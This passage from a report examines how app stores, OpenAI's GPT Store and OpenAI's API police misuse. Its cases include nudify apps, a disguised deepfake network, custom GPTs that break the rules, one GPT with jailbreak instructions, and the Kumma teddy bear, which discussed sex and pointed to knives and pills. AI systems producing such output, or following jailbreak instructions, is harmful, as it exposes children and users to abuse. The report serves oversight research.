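The percentages apply only to this set of apps. They don't measure what share of real offenders the two companies stopped, because real offenders may try different things. The team also checked children's apps that were already public, and found violations in 31 of 755 Alexa apps and in one of Google's full set of 114. The Alexa apps were not a random sample, since the researchers had picked ones with privacy policies or poor ratings. For safety, they removed the forbidden content from their own apps soon after certification and checked that no members of the public had encountered it.

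Voice apps are harder to inspect than phone apps because the program runs on a server the developer controls. The certifier hears the app's replies but does not examine its code, and developers could change that code at any time without a new certification. Amazon could have inspected the code for 203 of the 234 test apps because it hosted them, but the researchers saw no sign that anyone did.

Amazon told the team that it had added further checks, and Google promised continued improvements. But a later paper, *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022), argues that the design of both voice platforms makes proper certification intractable, and that users trust the apps too much because the voice stores look like phone app stores.

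*Analyzing Ad Prevalence, Characteristics, and Compliance in Alexa Skills* (2025) examined 45,477 Alexa apps and found advertising or promotion in 13.58% of them. The researchers' software flagged about 29% of the advertisements as possible violations of Amazon's rules, and Amazon paid the researchers a reward for reporting the problem. The study covered only advertising and submitted no new test apps, so it cannot show how Amazon's certification would now perform on the 2020 set.

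### Undressing apps that a search could find

In 2026, outsiders repeatedly found apps for undressing people in photographs by searching phone app stores and trying the results. This happened even though the stores can examine at least part of the program, which ought to make their inspections more reliable.

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, published a first count of AI "nudify" apps in January. It found 55 on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store, or 64 different apps, since 38 were in both, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Investigation finds dozens of AI “nudify” apps operating across the App Store*. Apple and Google each removed more than two dozen after the group and CNBC contacted them.

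The Tech Transparency Project then tested the stores' search functions in *Dangerous by Design*, published in April. Its staff entered seven terms such as "undress" and "face swap", downloaded the top ten results for each and tried them on AI-generated pictures of women. Eighteen of 46 apps from Apple's store and 20 of 49 from Google's could show the women nude or scantily clad. Both stores also ran advertisements for undressing apps among the results and suggested search terms that led to more of them. Apple removed 15 apps after hearing of the findings, and Google removed seven.

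News reports have since combined these results. In *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight*, Gangwar (2026) writes that around 38 apps accounted for 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue. The 38 appears to be the sum of 18 and 20, so an app found in both stores would count twice. The 38 from January was a different figure, the number of apps that both stores carried.

The download total comes from AppMagic, a company that tracks the app market, and includes downloads for any purpose. Several of the apps were general photo editors, video makers or face-swapping tools that people may have wanted for harmless reasons. The number of people who used them to undress someone is unknown and could be far smaller. The January apps had over 700 million downloads between them, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. Some apps appeared in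 both investigations, so adding the two totals would count some downloads twice.

Reviewers missed these apps partly because the apps can be used in many ways. A face-swapping app does what its description promises, and the violation appears only when someone supplies a nude photograph. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores and found that 109 could make nonconsensual nudes. Another 16 refused some attempts. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told Indicator that the underlying models had no protection against this use and that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions.

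A reviewer who checks only that an app works as advertised will miss the problem. Finding it requires trying to misuse the app, as the Tech Transparency Project did with the apps' free features. Apple receives about 25,000 submissions a day, so it could not test every one for every possible abuse. But it could limit this test to apps that alter photographs of people, which are easy to recognise.

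One case in the April investigation also involved xAI. A chat and photo-editing app in Apple's store sent images to Grok, and the app produced a topless picture of a woman when the group asked for one using a test photograph. Grok's own phone apps already refused such requests. The developer said he had not known that Grok could produce such images and tightened the settings. xAI did not answer questions. Apple could have found the fault in review, or the developer before release, and xAI could have refused the request on its own servers, but the outside group was the first to report it.

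### The disguised network

The apps that WIRED exposed on 2 November 2026 were much harder to find by searching. They offered pet portraits, language lessons and workout coaching, but contained hidden tools for making sexual deepfakes of people from uploaded photographs, including scenes of sexual violence. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026) recounts that WIRED linked more than 400 apps and web domains to the network. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, who had also studied Grok's images on X, investigated how the apps worked. They behaved differently after approval than they had in review.

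The 400 includes web domains, so it isn't the number of apps that passed review. Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED asked about them. Bouchaud found 27 live on Google Play in September, with more than 350,000 downloads in total. Some apps may have been in both stores, and others may have left earlier. The downloads are far fewer than the 483 million in the April investigation, but these apps seem to have existed mainly to sell deepfakes. WIRED judged the pet-portrait service to be a cover.

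The network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week. Bouchaud traced the first ones to late 2025 and found a surge in the spring of 2026. One of the most popular dated from December 2025 and had over 100,000 downloads on Google Play. Google removed it shortly before WIRED got in touch.

Many of the apps were rated for all ages. In *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds*, Patel (2026) quotes a Google Play review warning that an app contained templates for making child abuse material and did not check users' ages.

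The researchers found the network by following links in thousands of explicit video advertisements on Meta's platforms, Facebook and Instagram. The links led to the apps' pages in the two stores. WIRED's review of the domains suggests that KeLing Technology Limited, a company registered in Hong Kong, and developers in China ran the network. Meta says it had already banned KeLing from advertising in 2025, after the company ignored a legal demand to stop. KeLing did not respond to WIRED's inquiry, and public traces of its connection to the tools seemed to disappear afterward.

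Banning one company did not stop the advertisements. Bouchaud found tens of thousands of them after the start of 2026, which gave false names for the payer. When WIRED sent Meta the list of domains, Meta connected them to more than 3,000 advertisements and said it had already removed two-thirds. According to Bot Mutiny, Meta later acted against 5,200 users, 11,600 advertising accounts, 15,000 pages and over 4,700 business pages, and stopped 209 apps from advertising.

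Each company held part of the evidence. Meta had the explicit advertisements and the accounts that paid for them. Apple and Google had the apps and the developers' accounts, and users could pay through Apple Pay and Google Pay. Meta could not remove apps from the stores, though it could follow its advertisers' links to them as easily as the researchers did. Apple and Google could remove the apps, but the advertisements that revealed the apps' purpose ran on Meta's service.

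Google had taken down most of the apps before WIRED contacted it. Google did not answer WIRED's questions, so it is unclear whether its own checks found the apps or someone reported them. Apple acted after a journalist supplied the domains. Similar apps and advertisements were still appearing as WIRED finished its investigation.

### Content that changes after approval

Apple said the 19 apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers had later replaced the content of the websites that supplied the apps' material. If this is right, the inspection may have worked as intended and still failed to protect anyone. Reviewers approve an app based on the program and what its server sends on the day of the review. A developer who later changes only what the server sends submits no update for reviewers to check.

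The 2020 experiment showed this weakness in voice apps, and it matters more as developers add AI to ordinary phone apps. An app that uses a large model usually sends requests to a server, where the developer can switch to another model or loosen its filters without changing the program on the phone. A store could refuse all apps that depend on remote content, but that would also exclude news, shopping and most AI services.

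The alternative is to keep inspecting apps after publication. Google says it does this, which may be how it found many of the network's apps. Repeated inspections help only if the inspector sees what ordinary users see, and a disguised app is built to prevent that. For such apps, advertisements, payments and complaints can be better evidence than another inspection.

Apple responded in part by revising its rules. In its announcement, reproduced in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026), Apple said the changes "strengthen and extend" existing protections. It said it had long prohibited pornographic apps, including those that make sexual images of real people without consent, and that its rules already banned apps that hide their purpose during review.

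Michael Tsai, a software developer, took this as an admission that Apple had never lacked a rule. In his view, App Review cannot prevent bait-and-switch and can only punish it afterwards. The 59,000 removals in 2025 support his point that Apple acts after publication. But he goes too far in saying that review cannot prevent bait-and-switch, because Apple also rejected 22,000 submissions with hidden features before anyone could download them. Still, a clearer rule would not have helped reviewers who, by Apple's account, saw nothing wrong. It might help Apple deal with apps that openly undress people, where developers have argued about what the rules allow. The makers of one app in the April investigation said that swimwear was not sexual content "under any standard definition".

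When Apple punishes developers after the fact, one who misreads a vague rule can lose every app they own. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, wrote in posts quoted by Tsai that Apple had closed the account of an AI photo app's developer with a letter that cited no app, date or screenshot. In his time, a separate fraud team decided such cases and closed accounts only for real fraud, such as payment fraud or manipulated ratings. He says reviewers have been closing accounts themselves since about mid-2026, without any oversight that he can see.

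Apple's figures don't show how often this happens. In 2025 developers appealed against 10,127 account closures, and Apple reversed 499, or about 5%. It restored 423 apps after 26,305 appeals against removal, or 1.6%. Apple says most appeals fail because most of these cases involved fraud or illegality. But Apple decides the appeals itself, so a wrongful closure it declines to reverse counts as correct in its figures.

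## OpenAI's GPT Store: narrow chatbots on a general model

OpenAI runs both the GPT Store, which opened in January 2024, and the chatbots in it. This largely avoids a problem with Apple's and Google's stores, where apps often depend on servers that their developers control and can change after approval.

Each chatbot in the GPT Store is a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, such as teaching algebra or planning holidays. The builder writes instructions in ordinary language, which the model receives at the start of every conversation. The builder can also upload reference files, turn on tools such as web search, and connect the GPT to outside services. None of this changes the model's weights, so an algebra tutor and a holiday planner are the same general model with different instructions, files and tools.

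### What OpenAI checks and what it can see

At launch, OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* announced a review process with human and automated checks. The current rules, in OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, mention only automated checks, which a GPT "may" have to pass before wider release. Builders may also have to verify their name through billing details or prove they own a website. If the GPT connects to an outside service through what OpenAI calls an action, the builder must supply a valid link to a privacy policy.

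When OpenAI blocks a GPT, the builder can change it and try again or, in some cases, appeal. According to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*, builders can't edit or share a GPT during an appeal but may still be able to use it privately, so the block protects the public more than it restricts the builder. Builders can also edit a GPT after publication, and the publishing rules do not mention a new review after an edit.

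OpenAI can see more here than in most of the arrangements described so far. It holds the builder's instructions and files, its servers process every message, and end users must sign in to chat. It also has a description of what each GPT is for, so it could notice when a recipe helper starts receiving questions about malware. Builders cannot read other people's conversations with their GPTs, as OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* explains, so they are poorly placed to notice misuse.

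OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs and move builders to plugins, which also combine instructions, files and connected apps. People with personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs. *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, quoted this restriction on 18 August. Many customers on the Enterprise plan lost the ability to create GPTs on 26 October. OpenAI is due to retire their existing GPTs on 11 December 2026, or in February 2027 for some government users and customers with an approved delay. GPTs on personal accounts still work, and OpenAI's general help page gives no retirement date for them.

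OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* set 3 April 2026 as the last day for custom GPTs to use GPT-4o, one of the models behind the research below. When OpenAI withdraws a model, it switches the GPTs that used it to a similar current one. The research therefore covers the store with older models, and current models may refuse more or fewer requests.

### Testing 782 GPTs with forbidden requests

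In *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025), Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues tested whether GPTs would do things that OpenAI's rules forbid. They chose three subjects that the rules mention and searched the store for related words.

| Category | Search words | What the rules forbid | GPTs with at least one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic | girlfriend, boyfriend, romantic, relationship, sex | GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship | 98.0% |
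| Academic | academic, homework, assignment, exam, research | Academic dishonesty | About two-thirds |
| Cybersecurity | hacker, hacking, cybersecurity, code, coding | Compromising other people's privacy | 7.4% |

The search returned 821 GPTs. The researchers excluded 19 that had no description and lost 20 to technical failures, which left 782.

GPT-4o read each GPT's name and description and wrote questions to match. Some were direct requests for something forbidden, such as steps for building a tool to monitor a person's online activity without consent. Others disguised the request in a story or role-play. When three of the researchers labelled a sample of the answers, they agreed closely on the direct questions but hardly better than chance on the disguised ones. The main test therefore used five direct questions for each GPT and no tricks for getting past safeguards.

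GPT-4o also judged the answers against the researchers' more detailed versions of OpenAI's rules. A GPT counted as violating the rules if any of its five answers did. By this standard, 459 of the 782 GPTs (58.7%) broke them.

To check the judge, one researcher labelled 40 question-and-answer pairs without seeing its verdicts. The judge matched the researcher on 39 of the 40 pairs, an accuracy of 97.5%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.975. Because the sample was so small, the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 87%.

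Small errors also add up over five answers. If the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable answers, it would flag about 12% of the GPTs that gave five acceptable ones. Its error rate was probably lower in cybersecurity, where it flagged only 7.4% of GPTs in total. Errors of this size could shift the overall result by several percentage points but could not explain the large differences between categories.

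The 58.7% figure applies only to the GPTs that these searches found, and a different mix of subjects would have changed it. A search for "girlfriend" finds GPTs whose purpose breaks OpenAI's rules. Searches for words such as "research" and "code" also find ordinary tools. One popular GPT was advertised only for searching and summarising documents, but it wrote a complete university essay on request.

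Whether a GPT helps can depend on what the user reveals. One cybersecurity GPT gave technical help with monitoring tools when the request mentioned network administration, but refused when the request stated that the person being monitored had not consented. It helped again when the researchers left out any mention of consent, which someone planning to spy on a partner could also do.

### How much the builders' instructions changed

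A custom GPT might break a rule because of its builder's instructions or because the underlying model would have given the same answer anyway. To separate the two, Rodriguez and colleagues put the same questions to ordinary ChatGPT, running first GPT-4 and then GPT-4o. They managed to repeat the test for 688 of the 782 GPTs. These are the results for GPT-4:

| | Ordinary ChatGPT broke the rules | Ordinary ChatGPT kept to the rules |
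|---|---|---|
| **Custom GPT broke the rules** | 348 | 34 |
| **Custom GPT kept to the rules** | 14 | 292 |

The custom GPT and ordinary ChatGPT had the same result in 640 cases (93%), and the figures for GPT-4o were almost identical. Of the 382 custom GPTs that broke the rules, 348 (91%) did so on a set of questions that also led ordinary ChatGPT to break them.

The researchers conclude that most violations come from the model and that customization tends to amplify them. The counts support the first conclusion better than the second, because ordinary ChatGPT broke the rules on 362 sets of questions and the custom GPTs on 382, a rise of about three percentage points. But the counts don't measure how serious each violation was. Several romantic GPTs adopted a partner's personality or advertised similar chatbots elsewhere, which ordinary ChatGPT did not do.

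The comparison is also less informative for the romantic category than for essays. OpenAI's rule forbids GPTs *dedicated* to romantic companionship, which ordinary ChatGPT is not, though it may produce romantic replies when asked. Someone who publishes a girlfriend GPT breaks the rule by choosing that purpose, even if the model would have produced similar words without any instructions.

The same table gives partial evidence on whether labelling a GPT as a narrow tool restricts what the model will do. On the 362 sets of questions where ordinary ChatGPT broke the rules, the custom GPT followed them only 14 times, or about 4%, so the builders' instructions rarely made the model more restrained. However, the researchers wrote their questions to suit each GPT's subject, so they did not measure how often an algebra tutor would answer a question about malware. The essay from the document summariser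 shows that a GPT can go beyond its advertised job, but not how often this happens.

### Counting GPTs that advertise misuse

In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues looked for GPTs whose public listings revealed an intention to break the rules. Every two weeks from March to October 2024, their software searched the store for 10,000 common English words, collecting 755,297 GPTs in total. People had made more than three million GPTs by January 2024, but builders could keep theirs private.

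A smaller version of GPT-4o scored each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions for signs of misuse in 11 forbidden areas. Two researchers then read the 3,166 high-scoring listings and kept the 2,051 that both considered misuse. These GPTs covered ten of the areas, and none involved the eleventh, child sexual abuse material. Illegal activity was the largest area with 710 GPTs, followed by fraud with 544 and economic harm, which included gambling, with 338. Some GPTs fell into more than one area.

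The 2,051 misused GPTs make up 0.27% of those collected. The true share is probably higher, because the team's cut-off missed about 17% of misused GPTs in a test on listings that already had fairly high scores. The method also misses GPTs whose builders hide their purpose.

The team looked for some of those builders by checking the websites linked to GPTs, and found 50 malicious sites linked from the pages of 446 GPTs. One builder had published 21 GPTs on subjects such as cryptocurrency, with arrows in their descriptions directing people to a link. The linked site passed a security scan but forwarded visitors to a phishing site. Builders have to prove that they own the sites they link to, but proof of ownership doesn't show that the sites are safe.

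Shen and colleagues also report 28,464 "conversation flows". Each flow is a single message between parts of the system, such as the user, the model and a tool, not a whole conversation. The flows came from 4,579 conversations with 1,314 GPTs that the team had already judged to be misused, so they are not evidence of how the rest of the store behaves.

GPTs that advertised misuse often failed to deliver it in these conversations, evidently because the model's safeguards were still stopping many requests. Among the GPTs that used no tools, those in the illegal-activity area answered 77% of their own suggested questions, while those in the hate-speech area answered only 46%.

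Some builders found ways around the safeguards. One GPT explained how to cross borders without legal permission, and its hidden instructions contained a jailbreak (text meant to make a model ignore its restrictions). GPTs that called outside services answered every question about illegal activity, but this is weak evidence because only 22 GPTs and 49 conversations, across all areas, relied on outside services alone. On questions about economic harm, they answered less often than GPTs without tools, mainly because their connections to those services failed.

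### Why the two results differ

The two studies examined different GPTs and counted different things.

| | Rodriguez and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPTs examined | 782, found with 15 words on three sensitive subjects | 755,297, found with 10,000 common words |
| Evidence | Answers to five forbidden requests | Name, description and suggested questions |
| Standard | At least one answer broke the rules | Two researchers both saw misuse |
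| Result | 459 GPTs, or 58.7% | 2,051 GPTs, or 0.27% |

The document summariser that wrote an essay counts as a violation in the first study, but nothing in its listing would have counted as one in the second. A GPT that advertises hate speech counts in the second study even if the model refuses every request. The studies also applied different rules. Shen and colleagues had no category for romantic companionship, where Rodriguez and colleagues found violations in nearly every GPT.

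The 58.7% can't be generalized to the whole store, and the 0.27% isn't the share of GPTs capable of harm. Neither study measured how often real users got forbidden answers. Only OpenAI could estimate that, using its records.

### What OpenAI removed after reports

Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 GPTs to OpenAI on 11 September 2024. By 25 September, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, the largest wave of removals in the team's data. Many had been available for months. Because OpenAI hosts the GPTs, it doesn't have to track down installed copies, as a phone app store might have to.

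The team found five builders who made new misused GPTs after losing earlier ones. One had published "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]", which disappeared around the end of July 2024. By 3 August the same builder had created "Vortex GPT".

Rodriguez and colleagues had less success. They emailed their evidence to OpenAI, which replied five days later, asking them to report each GPT through a public form. They considered this unworkable for so many GPTs. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were gone. They don't say how many they had reported, so the removal rates can't be compared. One possible reason for the difference is that a listing that advertises a jailbreak is easy to confirm and remove. Removing a GPT because it writes essays would achieve little while ordinary ChatGPT also writes them.

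OpenAI could have run both kinds of check itself. Writing the questions and judging the answers for 782 GPTs cost Rodriguez and colleagues $10.06. At that rate, testing all 755,297 GPTs would cost about $9,700, plus the cost of running the GPTs. The outside researchers were limited by how many messages OpenAI lets each account send. Shen and colleagues calculated that sending even one question to every GPT would take them years.

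### Where OpenAI's view ends

When a GPT has an action, the model decides during the conversation whether to use it. If so, it picks out the information the outside service needs, such as an email address or a location, and ChatGPT sends it. ChatGPT may ask the user for approval first. OpenAI's servers handle the request and the reply, but OpenAI warns users that it does not audit or control how the service uses or stores their data.

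Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues examined what data GPTs could send in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*. Of the 343,122 GPTs they started with, 8,192 (2.4%) had at least one action. They could reliably read the builder's list of data fields for 5,286 of these.

Those GPTs had 44,102 fields in total. Software trained on 775 hand-labelled examples sorted the fields by type and classified about 35% of them as able to carry sensitive or personal information. The team studied how builders had configured the actions, so it could not tell how often users supplied this information or what the services did with it.

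Only 15% of the corresponding privacy policies fully disclosed the data involved. OpenAI requires a valid link to a policy, but the link can be valid even if the policy is incomplete or wrong.

An action also lets a GPT show content that OpenAI's model did not write. Shen and colleagues found a GPT that displayed material from a Japanese seller of adult videos in the chat. Whoever runs the outside service can change what it returns at any time, as the developers of the disguised phone apps did, though OpenAI could screen each reply as it arrives.

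### Restricting inputs, outputs and tools

A product's label can describe a narrow purpose without limiting what a user can get from it. A builder can instruct a GPT to answer only algebra questions, and the model may usually follow that instruction, but the user can still type anything and the model can still write anything. Enforcing the limit requires software outside the model.

Suppose a company builds an algebra tutor where pupils choose an exercise from a list and enter a number as their answer. The model reads the number and selects one of four hints a teacher has written. The pupil can't request an essay because the form accepts only a number. Even if the model wrote an essay, the software would not display it. The model is as general as before, but the pupil can use very little of its ability. The tutor is also less useful, since it can't help with an exercise that isn't on the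 list.

Custom GPTs have no settings that restrict inputs and outputs in this way, but they allow some control over tools. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* explains that an organisation can limit actions to a list of approved internet domains. If the list is empty, GPTs made in that organisation can't use actions at all. The organisation can also block GPTs made by outsiders or allow only those it has approved.

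These controls limit where a GPT can send data and where it can get material, but not what the model writes. In 73.5% of the conversations that Shen and colleagues held with misused GPTs, the GPT used no tools, so restrictions on tools would have made no difference.

A builder who wants stricter limits needs to control the interface. OpenAI directs builders who want an assistant in their own product to its API, where they can write software like the algebra tutor's. OpenAI then has to rely on the builder to keep those limits in place.

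## From approving every application to suspending a toymaker: OpenAI's API

When OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, developers had to request access, and OpenAI reviewed each application before the public could use it. By the end of 2022, it had dropped both requirements and relied on monitoring instead. Three years later, a consumer group reported that a teddy bear running on one of OpenAI's models would explain sexual bondage, and OpenAI suspended the toymaker the next day.

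Under the old system, OpenAI knew what a customer was building before anyone used it, but now it has to work that out from API traffic or hear it from someone else.

### Approval before launch

The API let developers' programs send plain text to GPT-3, which continued it. OpenAI said at the time that it could not anticipate every use, and that hosting the model let it adjust access if some uses proved harmful. Shevlane made the same case for structured access. The API began as a private beta, and OpenAI required a "production review" before any application went live. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported the use, how open-ended and risky it was, how the developer would deal with misuse, and who the end users would be.

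OpenAI considered an application especially easy to misuse if it let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It considered an application safer if the developer restricted topics, kept inputs and outputs short, filtered content or had a person check the results. OpenAI would probably have readily approved the algebra tutor described earlier.

Packt's *Going live*, part of a programming guide to GPT-3, explains that an application counted as live once it served more than five people, including the developer's own colleagues. A developer who went live without approval could lose access immediately and permanently.

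In its review form, OpenAI asked developers about their users, the length of inputs and outputs, and safety measures such as filters and rate limits. Developers also had to send a video of each feature, up to two minutes long, showing the application handling at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI typically replied within two business days.

The delay was therefore short, but the outcome was hard to predict. OpenAI judged each application individually, and according to Packt's *Understanding use case guidelines*, developers could find out whether theirs was acceptable only by applying. A developer could finish a product before learning that OpenAI would not allow it. The guidelines also changed. According to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company clarified in February 2021 that it did not permit tweet and Instagram post generators, and two weeks later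 it added detailed requirements for individual cases.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 by March 2021. That is about eight new applications a week since the launch, not counting those OpenAI refused, so a small team could have examined each one.

### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from a small company called Latitude, was among the early applications. Players typed whatever they liked, and GPT-3 continued the story. In April 2021, according to WIRED, OpenAI found through its monitoring that some players were prompting the game to produce sexual stories about children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately.

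Latitude introduced a filter, and many players protested. Some complained that it flagged innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Others were angry that Latitude planned to have staff read flagged stories, which players had written thinking they were private. A false alarm could lead staff to read a sexual story that involved only adults and broke no rule.

According to WIRED, OpenAI noticed this problem itself. Approval had not prevented it, because a reviewer could see that the game was open-ended but could not foresee what thousands of players would type. Monitoring revealed it, but the remedy reduced the privacy of many players who had done nothing wrong. People writing private fantasies had more to lose from this than customers of an invoice-reading application, who might accept that a stranger will occasionally check a flagged invoice.

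In November 2021, OpenAI (2021) announced a ban on adult content on the API because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. The announcement did not mention AI Dungeon, but the filter had also failed to distinguish them reliably. Latitude later used models from other suppliers as well.

### The misuse OpenAI had not expected

OpenAI had designed its early restrictions around political disinformation. It limited the length of the model's answers because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that a trial of longer answers showed that these limits had little effect on violations. The company had come to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be a greater risk.

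By then, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. Some were promoting dubious medical products through spam, and others were acting out racist fantasies. Its first risk assessments had given more prominence to influence operations than to either of these misuses. OpenAI acknowledged that it had responded more slowly where it had no clear policy.

These figures don't show how well approval worked, because OpenAI did not say how many of the offenders had an approved application, and anyone with access could experiment with up to five users before needing approval. But they show that any review before launch can overlook misuse the reviewers don't expect, since OpenAI learned about some of the misuse only by watching people use the model.

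### How OpenAI withdrew the requirement

OpenAI relaxed its supervision in stages.

| Date | What developers needed |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | An invitation to the private beta, and approval before launch |
| 18 November 2021 | Approval before launch, but no more waiting list |
| 25 October 2022 | A submitted form, with no need to wait for an answer |
| 9 November 2022 | Neither approval nor registration |

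OpenAI said it could end the waiting list because of better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more closely and a free content filter for developers. In March 2022 it added that it had become more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

The form that let developers launch without waiting was much shorter than the original. OpenAI asked for a description of about two sentences, a recording of less than two minutes and confirmation that the application followed its rules. Developers also had to send codes that distinguish one end user from another. OpenAI now only recommends these codes, although requiring them would help it monitor use after approval.

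OpenAI then replaced registration with what it called a combination of automated and manual monitoring. A developer's forum post, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, quotes the company as believing this would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers". The quoted explanation includes no figures to show that monitoring prevents misuse more effectively. The claim about reducing friction is easier to accept, and less friction gave OpenAI a commercial reason to make the change whether or not monitoring worked better.

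Registration had given OpenAI a description of each product and its intended users. When OpenAI ended registration, it lost a routine way to learn that a customer was making a product for children.

### Testing three talking toys

In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, included AI toys in its annual toy-safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The group bought four toys, one of which could not hold an internet connection long enough for a full test. The others were Miko 3, a small robot with a screen; Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio and unrelated to xAI's chatbot of the same name; and Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from Singapore-based FoloToy.

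The researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. They tried brief exchanges and conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting.

| | Curio's Grok | Miko 3 | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised ages | 3 to 12 | 5 to 10 | None given |
| Dangerous objects it helped to find | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags |
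| Mature topics, brief exchanges | Often changed the subject | Usually suggested asking an adult | Gave some information, then tried to change the subject |
| Mature topics, long conversations | Kept to clear limits | Remembered too little for a long conversation | Discussed sex in explicit detail |

Kumma became more explicit as conversations went on. In one, a researcher moved from the children's cartoon Peppa Pig to dating and then used the word "kink". Kumma listed several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations, it gave instructions for tying up a partner and described sexual role-play that the researchers had not suggested, between teachers and students and between parents and children.

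Miko 3 avoided some of this because it usually retained nothing from earlier questions. This made it a duller companion, but it also prevented a researcher from leading it step by step towards a forbidden subject. The limit worked much like the constraints OpenAI had encouraged in 2020.

Adults asked all the questions, sometimes persistently, and the toys answered the same question differently at different times. The researchers thought a child was unlikely to bring up "kink". Their test showed what Kumma could say to a child, but it did not measure how often children heard such answers.

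Kumma's owners could also use a website to choose which model it ran on. The sexual conversations and the answers researchers got about where to find knives and pills came from the default, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The toy's step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came from a model made by the French company Mistral. News reports often did not distinguish between these results, but OpenAI could correct only some of them.

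### What OpenAI could tell from the requests

When a child talks to Kumma, a toy bear, OpenAI's API receives requests from a company's software. In a toy of this kind, software typically turns speech into text before sending it to the model, which removes the child's voice, the clearest sign of the speaker's age. The text also lacks a child's spelling mistakes, because the software writes it.

OpenAI still knew which account sent the requests, and toymakers usually include instructions telling the model what character to play. If FoloToy's instructions described a teddy bear for young children, OpenAI could have found them with a simple search. Chat software also commonly resends the earlier conversation with each new message, so the model's provider may see Peppa Pig and bondage in the same request. That combination is suspicious even on a general platform, where either subject alone would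 not be.

Kumma was a narrow product, a bear that chats with a child, but OpenAI received its requests as part of general traffic in which adults also ask about sex. A provider benefits from the uniformity of a narrow product's requests only if it knows which requests come from that product. If OpenAI had known that an account served a children's toy, it could have treated almost any explicit answer as a reason to investigate.

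Before publishing, PIRG asked OpenAI about companies that used its models in children's products. OpenAI replied that no one under 13 could use its models, but referred the group to rules requiring customers to "keep minors safe". It said it monitored use and gave customers tools for detecting harmful content. PIRG could not establish whether customers had to use the tools. It also asked why OpenAI let other companies offer young children something OpenAI did not offer them itself.

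After the report came out, OpenAI told Gizmodo that it monitored and enforced its rules for every developer (*AI-Powered Teddy Bear Caught Talking About Sexual Fetishes*). Nothing in its statements suggests that this monitoring had flagged FoloToy before PIRG did. Sexual conversations may have been so rare in real use that there was little to find, and OpenAI's rules for minors only loosely covered the bear's advice on finding knives.

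An earlier spam campaign shows that even frequent misuse can escape notice. A program called AkiraBot used an OpenAI model to write a different advertisement for each website it targeted, so that filters looking for repeated text would miss the messages. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* reports that the activity went unnoticed for four months. OpenAI closed the account after the security company SentinelOne reported it. The messages resembled ordinary marketing copy, and the clearest evidence of abuse was on the websites that received them.

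### The suspension and what followed

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. By the next day, OpenAI had told the group that it had suspended FoloToy, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker* reported that FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma but then stopped selling all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit.

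OpenAI acted much faster than xAI did over Grok's bikini edits, but it also had less to lose, since it could cut off one small customer without changing any of its own products. Landymore asked whether OpenAI would do the same to Mattel, the maker of Barbie, with which it had recently announced a partnership. FoloToy's case doesn't show whether it would, and is only modest evidence that a provider polices its customers more strictly than itself.

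The suspension did not give OpenAI control over the bears already in people's homes. The toy's software could call several suppliers, so it could keep working without OpenAI. An owner who had selected Mistral's model, for example, did not need OpenAI's. FoloToy also reportedly turned to Coze, a chatbot platform from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

FoloToy resumed sales on Monday 24 November, ten days after the suspension became public. It said it had spent a "full week" on review and testing and had strengthened its safeguards. The website for choosing a model now offered two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore took this as a sign that the suspension was over, though neither company confirmed it.

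The headline was probably too definite. According to Landymore in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, OpenAI told PIRG in March 2026 that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it did not have. It may also have opened an account under another name, used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download, or gone through a reseller. If it used a downloadable model or a reseller, OpenAI could have been telling the truth about the suspension while FoloToy went on using OpenAI's technology.

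OpenAI could have checked FoloToy's bear against its own records by buying one, asking it a distinctive question and searching its API logs for the words. This would work only for requests that reached OpenAI's servers and that it had kept, so it would not find a toy running a downloaded model.

### Later tests and the rules for children's products

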